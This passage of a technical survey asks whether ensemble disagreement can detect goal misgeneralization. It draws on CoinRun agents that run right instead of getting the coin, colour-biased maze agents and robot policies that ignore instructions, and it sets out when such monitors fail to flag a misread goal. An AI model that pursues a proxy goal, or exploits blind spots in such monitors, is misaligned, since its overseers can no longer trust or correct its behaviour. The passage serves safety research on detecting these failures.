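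Shared mistakes were common on the ordinary sentences too. Of 9,815 examples, all 100 runs got 526 wrong. A typical run made about 1,570 mistakes, so about a third of its mistakes were on examples that every other run also got wrong. With independent mistakes, there would have been practically none. (Some of these examples probably have incorrect labels, and with three possible answers two runs can both be wrong and still disagree.)

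It is hard to predict from the design alone which of the two patterns an unfamiliar goal will produce. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work which found that the runs that relied on the word-overlap shortcut and the runs that generalized better lay in separate loss basins. One pretrained model can therefore lead to more than one basin, contrary to the general tendency.

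Some architectures allow much less variety among ensemble members. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks for linked data, which typically smooth information across neighbouring points. The ensemble members converged to very similar functions and kept agreeing when the inputs shifted and errors grew. Under those shifts, the ensemble improved on a single model by less than 3% on a standard measure of probabilistic predictions. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), about networks that replace engineering simulations, points out that a disagreement score does not compare new inputs with the training inputs. Developers have to test whether members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

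### Ensembles and single larger models

Ensembles' strong record under distribution shift seems hard to reconcile with the argument. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared ten-member ensembles with several other methods on images, text and advertising data. They distorted the images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity, and replaced categories in the advertising data with random ones.

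One measure was calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 80% confident in a group of predictions and 70% of them are right, the gap for that group is 0.10. The table gives its median and upper quartile over the shifted versions of each dataset.

| Dataset | One network, median | Ensemble, median | One network, upper quartile | Ensemble, upper quartile |
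|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.127 | 0.037 | 0.288 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.102 | 0.032 | 0.164 | 0.053 |
| Criteo (advertising) | 0.097 | 0.100 | 0.135 | 0.141 |

Ensembles were much better on the photographs and did best overall, though not on this measure for the advertising data. But every method's uncertainty estimates, including those of ensembles, got worse as the shift increased. The study measured the confidence of the members' averaged predictions, which depends only partly on their disagreement.

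Its test on bacterial DNA comes closer to measuring unanimous error. Classifiers trained on ten classes of bacteria were tested on a mixture of those classes and 60 unknown ones. Ensembles again did best, but even for the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right. Ten members can average 90% confidence in a class only if at least nine of them each give it a probability of 50% or more. So if the ensemble's accuracy at that confidence was also below 65%, near-unanimous mistakes must have been common.

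In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked how much of an ensemble's advantage comes from disagreement. They split the ensemble's uncertainty into disagreement and the members' average uncertainty, much as the variance formula for robot actions does. The uncertainty of each prediction is 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, and two members give the first class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The averaged prediction, 0.7, has an uncertainty of 0.42, so disagreement accounts for the remaining 0.08.

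As expected, disagreement was higher on shifted images than on familiar ones. But the difference nearly disappeared when the researchers compared familiar and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty. This held for ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, all with five members. In these tests, a detector that already used the members' uncertainty would have gained little from also using their disagreement.

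Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network that performed about equally well. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single small network. The two improvements correlated at 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones, so both helped with mostly the same images. More generally, ensembles did no better on shifted data than single models with the same performance on familiar data.

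Ovadia and colleagues had found that doubling the width of their networks did not reproduce the benefits of an ensemble. The two results are compatible because Abe and colleagues chose larger models that matched the ensemble's performance, while a network twice as wide may still fall short of a ten-member ensemble. Together, the results suggest that ensembles are a convenient way to get a better model, but the improvement is poor evidence that disagreement detects anything new.

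This conclusion applies less directly to goal-conditioned value functions. A classifier's probabilities give some measure of its uncertainty, but a value function usually returns a single number, such as −31, with no indication of how reliable it is. Disagreement may therefore add more information for value functions. The image shifts in these experiments also kept the original categories, whereas an unfamiliar goal can require behaviour that never appeared in training.

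### Disagreement in larger models

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, explain mathematically why ensembles resemble larger models. They studied random-feature models, which are simplified networks in which only the last layer is trained and the units before it stay random. Each ensemble member has more units than there are training examples, so it can fit the data exactly. Under mild conditions, the average of infinitely many such members makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model.

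Disagreement among the members is then their typical distance from that infinitely wide model, so it measures how much a prediction would change if the model were larger. A low score for an unfamiliar goal means that a larger model of the same kind would give nearly the same answer, but both answers will be wrong if models of that kind misinterpret the goal. In the example with the prominent colour, a larger model with the same bias towards colour would also turn the wrong way.

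Disagreement may also shrink as members get larger. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) demonstrates this first with 24 image classifiers, combined into groups by averaging their predictions. Larger groups disagreed less with one another. This is an ordinary effect of averaging. Chance differences between averages of M independent models shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√M, so groups of 12 differ only about 29% as much as individual models.

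Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network does something similar internally by averaging many partly independent components. He trained ensembles of ten digit classifiers at several widths. As the networks grew, their disagreement fell both on digits and on unfamiliar pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. He also extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network by switching off different weights, and these disagreed almost as much as a separately trained ensemble. The experiment is consistent with hidden variety inside the wide network but doesn't prove that averaging caused the decline. Width alone may not explain the decline either, since Ghasemipour and colleagues found that disagreement in their line example collapsed under one way of scaling the weights but not under another.

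More recent evidence from language models is more favourable. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides the avoidable part of a model's error into a portion that shows up as disagreement between members and a portion that does not. Both shrink as models grow, but the second shrinks faster. Disagreement therefore reflects a growing share of the avoidable error, and can become a better guide to the error that remains even as it falls in absolute terms. This trend is in overall loss, so it does not guarantee that members will disagree about any particular unfamiliar input.

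### When the ranking survives

The main reply to the shared-bias argument is that a detector only needs members to disagree more about unfamiliar goals than about familiar ones, even if the amount of disagreement is a poor measure of uncertainty. In the first linear example, the spread is 0.014 for the new goal and 0 for the training goals, so a detector would separate them perfectly.

Dern and colleagues identify a case in which this reply works for every input. If the random features follow a Gaussian distribution, the members' variance at an input x is

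variance(x) = c × r²(x) / (D − N − 1),

where D is the number of features, N is the number of training examples, and c is the same for all inputs. The term r²(x) is the variance of a Gaussian process, the same kind of coverage measure that Keller and colleagues' kernel-variance heads use. With 100 examples, increasing the number of features from 1,101 to 10,101 cuts the variance to a tenth everywhere. The scores become tiny but rank the inputs exactly as before. For a more realistic type of feature, the members' variance differed substantially from the Gaussian-process variance, so this guarantee no longer holds.

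Kirsch's results were mixed. When the digit classifiers grew wider, the gap in disagreement between digits and clothing narrowed, but the AUROC for telling them apart rose slightly. When he combined the 24 image classifiers into larger groups, the AUROC for detecting photographs of house numbers slowly declined. The decline was modest, but he notes that a difference of that size can separate the best detectors from simple baselines. Poor calibration, such as Ovadia and colleagues measured, is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a detector.

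However, the ranking can fail when randomness in training hides small differences in spread. If the random order of training examples leaves a spread of 0.02 on familiar goals, an unfamiliar goal with a spread of 0.014 will look familiar. The ranking also fails when a shared encoder merges two goals, because they then get identical scores and no threshold can separate them.

A strong shared bias can even make ensemble members disagree less on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. McCoy and colleagues' runs averaged only about 1% accuracy on passive sentences such as the one about the student and the doctor. Two runs can give different answers only if at least one of them is right, so a pair disagreed on at most about 3% of these sentences on average, compared with 6.9% of ordinary test sentences. A detector that counted differing answers would on average have rated the passive sentences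 as more familiar than the ordinary ones, even though the models were almost always wrong on the passive sentences and usually right on the ordinary ones.

A good overall AUROC can hide such failures. Suppose members disagree more about 80% of unfamiliar goals than about any familiar goal, while the other 20% have the same distribution of disagreement scores as familiar goals. The detector ranks the first group perfectly and the second no better than chance, so its AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. But it would be no more likely to flag a goal in the second group than a familiar goal.

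## When every member misreads the goal in the same way

A goal can look familiar even though training never distinguished its intended meaning from a proxy, a different goal that required the same behaviour throughout training. If every ensemble member learns the proxy, they will all pursue the wrong goal, and they may disagree too little to reveal the error.

### The coin that moved

In the CoinRun experiment of Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained on 100,000 generated levels in which the only reward came from touching a coin next to the wall at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" always earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place within reach, the agent generally still ran to the right-hand end. This happened consistently across training runs with different random seeds.

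It is hard to tell how often the agent misread the goal, because an agent running right often touches the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude policy that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava, so its success in most levels is little evidence that it was pursuing the coin. But Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

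The agent's value function had the same flaw. It gave much higher values near the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. There is therefore no reason to expect an ensemble of such value functions to disagree more when the coin is moved.

Adding a goal input to the CoinRun agent would not necessarily help. If the input were the word "coin" in every level, a network could ignore it without doing any worse. The same can happen with many different goals if each scene allows only one of them. In an extreme example from *HumanoidToolBench* (2026), a robot policy broke blocks of ice in 77% of attempts when told to do so, and in 84% when the instruction was "The weather is nice today". Each training scene determined its task, so the policy never needed the instruction. Two policies trained this way could agree almost perfectly even if both ignored the instruction.

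Success in training scenes can't rule out this problem. In one set of tasks in *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), four robot policies still succeeded in 49% to 82% of attempts when the instruction contained a random noun. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) tested object-target combinations absent from the demonstrations. When the policy failed the instructed task but completed another, the other was usually a demonstrated task with the same object or target. This is close to the CoinRun error, except that the policy had a goal input and partly used it.

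Goal inputs help when training makes them necessary. If the same scene appears with different goals, a policy that ignores the goal will fail on some of them. *InstructMove* (2026) found that a policy could use a new description to find a different object in an unchanged scene. But it often grasped something even when the named object was absent, so it had learned which object to pick but not when to pick nothing. A goal-conditioned agent can pursue some goals as intended and pursue a proxy in place of others.

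### Asking a supervisor for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a CoinRun agent could avoid the error by asking for help. The supervisor was a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the supervisor chose the first agent's action for that step. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared the methods at equal rates of asking.

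None of the methods used an ensemble. Five measured the agent's uncertainty about its next action: the probability of the most likely action, the probability of the action it chose, the network's raw scores for those two actions, and the entropy of all the action probabilities. The other two used Deep SVDD, a detector that learns to map training observations close to a central point and treats distance from that point as a sign of novelty. One was applied to the raw image and the other to the agent's features from the layer just before its action output.

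All seven methods got the coin more often than the agent did alone. The five action-based methods performed about equally well, but they had a serious flaw because the agent became uncertain only after it had made the mistake. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level, and mostly asked when it reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there.

Asking for help at random did significantly better than the action-based methods and about as well as Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests are spread over the whole level, so the supervisor can steer the agent towards the coin before it runs past. Improvement from asking for help is therefore weak evidence that a method detected the misplaced coin. Any detector in such a test should have to beat random requests made at the same rate.

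To see how much better the agent could do, the researchers trained two asking policies directly on the test levels, which would not normally be possible before deployment. Both did far better than every other method. The two policies received different inputs, which changed when they asked.

| Input to the asking policy | Requests when the coin was present | Requests when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
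| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

With the raw image, the policy consistently asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. With the internal features, it tended to ask near ledges, whether or not there was a coin, and let the supervisor find the best landing. This worked well because many of its training levels had the coin on a ledge. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all. This is plausible but not certain, because a policy may also ignore a faint signal when an easier strategy works. Earlier layers could also contain information about the coin that the last layer discards.

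If the conclusion is right, an ensemble of similar agents would have the same problem as an ensemble whose encoders merge two goals, because moving a coin that no member tracks couldn't change their disagreement. The members might still disagree at the right-hand wall, where the level unexpectedly continues, but that alarm would come as late as those of the action-based methods.

In the group's later benchmark, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025), Danesh, Trinh and colleagues compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back. They evaluated more than 2,600 asking policies in 19 environments, and no method came first in more than three of them. Asking at random, with a tuned probability, was again among the strongest methods. These results do not settle the matter, because the methods used action uncertainty, Deep SVDD or reinforcement learning,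 and the CoinRun test changed the difficulty of the levels rather than separating the coin from the right-hand end.

One result does fit the explanation about missing features. When Danesh and colleagues trained asking policies with access to the test conditions, adding the raw observation to the input improved results in 15 of the 19 environments. An agent trained only to do its task may not keep the information it would need to recognize its own limits.

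### At least one member must differ

Disagreement can reveal a misread goal only if at least one member has learned something different from the rest. That member may have learned the intended goal or another proxy, but its outputs must differ from the others' in the situation at hand. For example, a member that seeks the coin and one that runs right will agree until the two goals require different moves.

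Suppose there are two readings and each member independently learns the proxy with probability p. The chance that all k members learn it is

P(all learn the proxy) = p^k.

With p = 0.9 and five members, this is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The table shows how quickly the problem grows as p approaches 1.

| Chance that one member learns the proxy | All 5 learn it | All 10 learn it | Members needed for a 95% chance that at least one does not |
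|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 299 |

A single exception may not be enough to raise an alarm. If one member out of five values an action differently from the other four, the standard deviation is 0.4 times the gap between the two values. With one out of 29, it is only 0.18 times the gap. Adding members makes an exception more likely but also reduces its effect on the standard deviation. The largest difference between any two members would not shrink this way.

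Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal that a goal is ambiguous even if no member has learned the intended reading. If 70% of training runs learn one proxy and 30% learn another, five members all learn the same one only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵). In the other 83% of cases, their disagreement could expose the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found two proxies within a single agent. When they made the end wall permeable, the policy kept moving right and passed through it in all 114 cases, although the value function gave its highest values just before the wall.

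Assuming independence usually underestimates the chance that every member learns the proxy, because members share a bias. Suppose this bias is so strong for 80% of ambiguous goals that every run learns the proxy, while for the other 20% each run has an even chance of learning it. The average p is still 0.9, but the chance that all five members learn the proxy is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5⁵, or about 81% instead of 59%. With a thousand members, it would still be 80%. More generally, the average of p^k over goals is never less than the kth power of the average p, because the goals with the highest p dominate the average.

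### How often do training runs split?

The best evidence on how p varies comes from *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023). It follows up another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, in which an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent usually chose the gem, following colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a smaller maze and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels.

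Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference, so an ensemble of five of them would often have been unanimous. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line while others still chose the gem. The same ensemble could therefore agree about one ambiguous goal and split over another, much as in the calculation with a varying p.

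The agents that chose the green line may have learned to look for green rather than for lines. Images reach the network as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent could find the yellow line in training by looking for either red or green. Agents that relied on green would choose a green line, and those that relied on red would prefer the yellow gem. On this account, the agents were split between two proxies, and few had learned the intended goal. In a regression, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choices between the yellow gem and the red line, which supports this account but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

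Some readings are much rarer. The researchers trained another 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A random ensemble of five would include that agent about 1% of the time. The researchers found it by searching many comparisons for unusual behaviour, so this figure does not estimate how often an intended reading is that rare. None of these agents had a goal input, and the researchers did not compute disagreement scores, but the results show that changing only the random seed can produce different goals in some cases and almost never does in others.

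### How often training must separate goal and proxy

Developers can also lower p by including training cases in which the goal and the proxy require different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the error. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how many such levels are enough.

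A simple bound shows why a few training levels that separate the goal from the proxy may not be enough to rule out the proxy. Let α be the share of such levels, and let the total reward for any level lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always follows the proxy does as well as possible on the other levels, so its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most α. If α is 0.01 and training stops within 0.01 of the best average, the proxy is an acceptable solution. This proves only that training may settle on the proxy, so the researchers also ran experiments.

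The experiments used three small maze worlds. In one, a mouse was rewarded for reaching cheese that usually lay in a corner. In another, the cheese usually lay on a dish. In the third, an agent needed keys to open chests but could learn to collect keys for their own sake. With ordinary training, the agents pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels separated it from the goal in the corner and key worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. The share needed depends on the task, so 2% is not a safe general rule.

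In their alternative, minimax-regret training, an adversary selects levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that it earns much less than the best policy would. An agent that always goes to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there, but if the cheese is elsewhere and the best policy would earn 0.9 while the agent earns 0, its regret is 0.9. Rare separating levels therefore appear more often in training until the agent learns to handle them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average reward on any mix of the available levels is also within ε of the best possible.

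The method helped but did not always work. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when only 1% of levels separated it from the proxy. The strongest version, which used exact calculations of the best achievable reward, was robust in all three worlds even at the smallest positive shares of such levels tested, down to one in 100,000. Without those calculations, it did worse than ordinary training in the key world because it estimated regret poorly. If no available level separates the goal from the proxy, the adversary has none to select, but it can still succeed if it can create such levels by editing others.

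These thresholds suggest that ensemble disagreement can help only within a limited range. Nearly every member may learn the proxy far below the threshold and the goal far above it, so members are most likely to differ in between. A map of individual agents in the corner world gives some support for this. As α rose, the agents learned to reach the cheese in more positions instead of switching from proxy to goal all at once. If the boundary of those positions varies between seeds, members would disagree near it, but the study did not check this.

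Resampling the data would do little to widen the range. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training levels separate the goal from the proxy. A bootstrapped sample will typically contain 90 to 110 of them, so they still make up close to 1% of each member's training data. If the original data contain no such levels, the samples won't either. Training one member to minimize regret and the others normally might produce useful disagreement, but if that member reliably learns the intended goal, the developer could use it as the agent.

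Regret-based training also requires a correct reward in the separating levels and the ability to train on them. A robot that learns from a fixed set of demonstrations may have neither. Disagreement would be most valuable when developers can't correct the misreading in training, but that is also when members are least likely to differ.

### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have measured how well ensemble disagreement detects goal misgeneralization. The closest result is from Armstrong and colleagues, whose algorithm uses diversification, which means it deliberately looks for different explanations of the same data. In CoinRun, it produced two hypotheses about the reward, one for going right and one for getting the coin. An agent that pursued the average of the two rewards got the coin in 65.42% of levels, and one that learned from a person which hypothesis was correct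 got it in 71.70%. The algorithm needed to see 50 test levels with moved coins, though not their rewards, and the researchers did not use disagreement between the hypotheses as an alarm. The algorithm is proprietary, and the company behind it took part in the study, so independent replication would be particularly useful.

*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) used disagreement to guide an agent while it was acting. The agent followed an ensemble of ten policies when enough of them agreed on a move, and otherwise switched to a policy trained to explore. After training on 200 mazes, it solved 83% of new ones, compared with 66% for the previous best method. The levels in these tests were new, but the goal kept its usual meaning. In CoinRun, with the coin in its usual place, the method scored 8.8 out of 10, against 8.6 for standard training.

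A direct test could combine parts of these studies:

1. Train about 100 goal-conditioned agents that differ only in their seeds. Give them several goals, each of which always coincides with a proxy in training, such as an object that always lies in the same corner.
2. Test each agent alone in levels where goal and proxy separate, and record which one it pursues. This gives an estimate of p for each goal.
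3. Form many ensembles of five and compare their disagreement in these levels with their disagreement in other new levels where goal and proxy still coincide. Both sets must be equally new in other respects, or the detector could score well by recognizing unfamiliar layouts.
4. Report the AUROC separately for ensembles whose members all pursue the proxy. Small differences in their values might still reveal the problem even when their choices are identical.
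5. Record whether the alarm comes before the first wrong move, and compare the results with asking at random equally often.
6. Repeat the test with different values of α, including 0.

The experiment need not take much computing time. In the small maze that Ramanauskas and Şimşek built, one training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, so 100 runs would take about 67 hours. Adding goal inputs would probably make training slower, but the same trained agents could be combined into thousands of different ensembles.

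## Diversity from random differences between members

The simplest way to make ensemble members treat an unfamiliar goal differently is to vary something at random between them. Developers can vary the starting weights, the training data, the training settings, the architecture or the pretrained model, or add a fixed random function to each member. The options differ in the resources they require and, more importantly, in which goals they can make members disagree about.

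### Starting weights

Random starting weights take no extra work once a developer has decided to train several members. In deep networks they can lead to quite different solutions, as they did for some of the shortcuts in the BERT experiment. They add little diversity when training erases the effect of the starting point. In the two-feature linear example, where colour and place always matched in training, the members' outputs for a red goal on the left had a spread of only 0.014. Weight decay, a common penalty that pulls weights towards zero, removes even that small spread. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty strength of 0.01, each update multiplies the gap between the two weights by 0.999, so less than 1% of it remains after 5,000 updates. In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) point out that in linear regression, if the loss has a single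 best solution, every member reaches it wherever it started.

Many different neural networks can fit the same training data, but the members of an ensemble can still agree too much. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks on eleven points between −1 and 1. The correct output was 5 at the rightmost point and 0 at the other ten. An ensemble whose members differed only in their starting weights fitted all the points and showed almost no disagreement anywhere, even outside the range of the data.

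### Resampled data

In the same example, resampling produced wide disagreement to the right of the data, because some members' samples left out the point with the value 5. It changed almost nothing to the left, because every label there is 0 no matter which points are drawn. Resampling also does little for a goal-conditioned agent whose attempts at distant goals have all failed, since every member is still trained only on failures for those goals.

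Resampling also can't create disagreement about a feature that never varied independently in the data. If colour and place match in every training example, they match in every resample, so each member's output for a red goal on the left stays at its starting value.

With noisy labels, resampling can make the detector rate a familiar goal as less familiar than an unfamiliar one. Suppose the training data contain the red goal on the right twice, with labels of 0.9 and 1.1. A resample of these two examples has an average label of 0.9, 1 or 1.1, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, so the members' outputs for this familiar goal have a standard deviation of 0.07, five times that for the unfamiliar goal.

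Resampling is more useful when a handful of examples do separate two readings of a goal. If there are k such examples, a resample leaves out all of them with probability about 0.37^k. The last column gives the chance that an ensemble of five is mixed, so that at least one member has a separating example in its resample and at least one doesn't.

| Separating examples | Chance that a member sees none | Chance that five members are mixed |
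|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 89% |
| 2 | 14% | 52% |
| 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.02% |

For a robot, an "example" here should be a whole demonstration, because resampling individual time steps would give nearly every member part of every demonstration.

Osband and colleagues tested Bootstrapped DQN, the 2016 ensemble of Q-functions, on 49 Atari games, using ten members that shared their image-processing layers. It reached human-level scores 30% faster on average than a standard agent, and performance was similar whatever share of the data each member received. They suggest that resampling was unnecessary partly because the games are deterministic, so each recorded step is correct and contains no noise. Separate starting weights and Bellman targets may also have kept the members different enough. In a separate prediction task with noisy data, resampling was essential for useful uncertainty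 estimates.

The members of the Atari ensemble agreed at clearly crucial moments and disagreed at less important ones. This suits an agent that chooses its moves by vote, but a detector based on those votes could raise false alarms when the choice matters little, as it could at a fork with two good routes.

Bootstrapping has mostly given discouraging results in image classification. One common explanation is that each member sees only about 63% of the distinct training examples. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for this and still found no benefit over simpler baselines. Dwaracherla and colleagues reply that this result comes from small ensembles, data with little noise, and tests that score one prediction at a time.

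The last objection matters for detection because a prediction about one outcome may not show whether uncertainty comes from randomness or ignorance. Suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Both have a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss. The chance of two heads in a row is 25% for the fair coin but 50% for the other, since its second toss always matches its first. A good ensemble would represent the second coin with some members certain of heads and others certain of tails. Tests of joint predictions, which cover several outcomes at once, can give a better score for that disagreement.

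Dwaracherla and colleagues found that resampling improved joint predictions when some parts of the data were noisier than others. After they mislabeled a quarter of the images in five of CIFAR-10's ten categories, ensembles of ten improved when each member trained on a random 75% or 90% of the images. On the unaltered images, resampling had no advantage over well-tuned prior functions (described below), and training each member on only half the data made the results worse. Resampling therefore seems best suited to goals with few or unreliable demonstrations, and poorly suited to goals that depend on a distinction missing from the data.

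### Training settings and architectures

Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate or the strength of weight decay. In *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020) varied both these settings and the starting weights. Their method trains models with random settings, then builds an ensemble by repeatedly adding whichever model most improves the ensemble's predictions on held-out data. It then retrains the chosen settings from several starting points and selects again. With 100 random settings, building an ensemble of four can take up to 100 + 4 × 4 = 116 training runs. These ensembles beat ordinary deep ensembles on image classification, in both accuracy and uncertainty estimates.

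It is less clear that they would be better at detecting unfamiliar goals. The selection is based on predictions on held-out data, which normally resemble the training data, so it does not favor models that agree on familiar goals but interpret a new one differently.

Some settings also have no effect on how a model resolves an ambiguity. In the version of the linear example where colour is twice as prominent as place, almost every member turned right for a red goal on the left. Changing the learning rate wouldn't help, because training would follow the same direction to the same solution, only faster or slower. (In deep networks the learning rate can affect which solution training finds.)

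Changing the inputs or architecture can alter the bias itself. Suppose another member's camera makes place twice as prominent as colour. Its training inputs are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and its weights end near 0.2 and 0.4. For the red goal on the left, it outputs 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and turns left, while the original members output 0.6 and turn right. One member of each kind would reveal an ambiguity that a thousand members of the original kind would almost always miss. This works only if the developer varies something that happens to affect the ambiguous feature.

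### Randomized prior functions

The remedy that Osband and colleagues proposed in 2018 gives each member a random function that training can't erase. The output of member i for an input x is

Qᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) + β pᵢ(x),

where fᵢ is an ordinary trainable network, pᵢ is a network with fixed random weights, and β sets the size of the random part. Training adjusts fᵢ until the sum fits the data. On familiar inputs, fᵢ learns to cancel the random output, so the members agree. On unfamiliar inputs it has had no such training, and the random differences can remain. For a value function, the Bellman targets use the same sum, and each member computes its own.

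The table applies this to the linear example, with β = 1 and trainable weights that start at zero. The prior weights are for colour and place.

| Prior weights | Prior's output, red goal on the right | Trained part adds | Total | Total for red goal on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.3 |
| −1.1, 0.4 | −0.7 | 1.7 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 0.2, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.4 |

All three members give the correct output for the familiar goal. Training changes both weights equally, so its effects cancel in the output for the unfamiliar goal, which depends only on the prior. If the prior weights have a standard deviation of 1, the members' outputs for that goal have a spread of √2, or about 1.41, instead of 0.014.

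Priors can also overcome the bias towards a prominent feature. When colour is twice as prominent, adding priors leaves the average output for the red goal on the left at 0.6 but raises its spread from 0.018 to 1.79. About 37% of members then turn left. Five members would all turn the same way only about 11% of the time, whereas without priors they almost always would.

Larger starting weights would have the same effect in a linear model. In a deep network, though, the starting weights also influence how well training works, and a separate prior lets the developer choose the prior and the starting weights independently. Osband and colleagues also tried penalizing members for moving away from their random starting weights, but this worked much less well than adding a prior.

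For linear models with Gaussian noise, a version of the method is exactly Bayesian. The developer adds random noise to each member's labels and applies a matching penalty to the weights of fᵢ. The members are then random draws from the correct posterior distribution, and their variance at x is

variance(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX/σ² + I/λ)⁻¹x.

X is the table of training inputs, σ² is the variance of the noise, and λ is the variance of the prior weights. With λ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the two training examples give a spread of 0.07 for the familiar goal and 1.41 for the red goal on the left. With a hundred copies of each example, the spread falls to 0.007 for the familiar goal but stays at 1.41 for the red goal on the left, so disagreement still marks that goal as unfamiliar after training on more data of the same kind.

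The labels don't appear in the formula. In this case, disagreement measures how well the training inputs cover a new input, much as Keller and colleagues' kernel-variance heads do.

### Which goals a prior function flags

If the scale β is too small, ordinary training noise hides the effect. With β = 0.01, the spread for the unfamiliar goal returns to about 0.014. If β is too large, training takes longer to cancel the prior. In the linear example, each update removes 40% of the remaining error. After ten updates, the members' outputs for the familiar goal still have a spread of 0.009 with β = 1 and 0.09 with β = 10. Osband and colleagues saw both problems in a task where an agent must swing a pole upright. With small priors, the agent soon learned to do nothing, and larger priors took longer to cancel.

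The form of the random function determines which changes it responds to. A random network that takes pixels as input may change its output more when someone dims the lights than when someone moves the butter. One that takes the words of an instruction as input may respond as strongly to "grab the butter" as to "don't pick up the butter". Every new CoinRun level changes many pixels and a moved coin changes only a few, so members with generic priors might disagree about as much in ordinary new levels as in those with a moved coin. A better prior might be a random mixture of plausible goals, such as reaching the coin and running right, but the developer would then have to guess the possible misreadings in advance. Osband and colleagues leave open which priors suit which tasks.

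If a shared goal encoder gives a red mug and a blue mug the same encoding, a prior that reads only that encoding can't distinguish them either. The prior helps only if it reads the original image or instruction.

Suppose it does, and training included only the red mug. The trained part learns to cancel the prior's output for red, then applies the same correction to blue. Each member's output for the blue mug is therefore off by β times pᵢ(blue) − pᵢ(red). If the prior's outputs have a standard deviation of 1 for each mug and a correlation of ρ across members, then with β = 1 the spread is

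√(2(1 − ρ)).

This is 1.41 if the outputs are uncorrelated but 0.14 if the correlation is 0.99. Random networks often have similar outputs for similar inputs, so a prior may separate two sentences well but two nearly identical photographs poorly.

Letting the prior bypass a frozen encoder can also cause false alarms. Suppose both mugs appeared equally often in training and should have the same value. The encoder is then right to merge them, but the trained part can make only one correction for the prior's two different random outputs. If those outputs are unrelated, a spread of about 0.71 remains for both mugs, however long training lasts. The same would happen with two synonyms that the encoder correctly merges.

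### Tests of prior functions

The evidence from exploration is strong. In one test by Osband and colleagues, an agent earns a reward only if it moves right N times in a row, which is one of 2^N possible sequences, and each step right carries a small penalty. An ensemble of 20 with priors still learned the task as N grew, with training time increasing roughly as N³, while ensembles without priors scaled poorly to large problems. In the pole task, only the agent with priors ever scored above zero. Priors also made a large difference in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, even though the members shared their image-processing layers, so a shared encoder can still work if it keeps the important situations distinct. These experiments measured how well agents explored, and exploration can succeed despite many false alarms.

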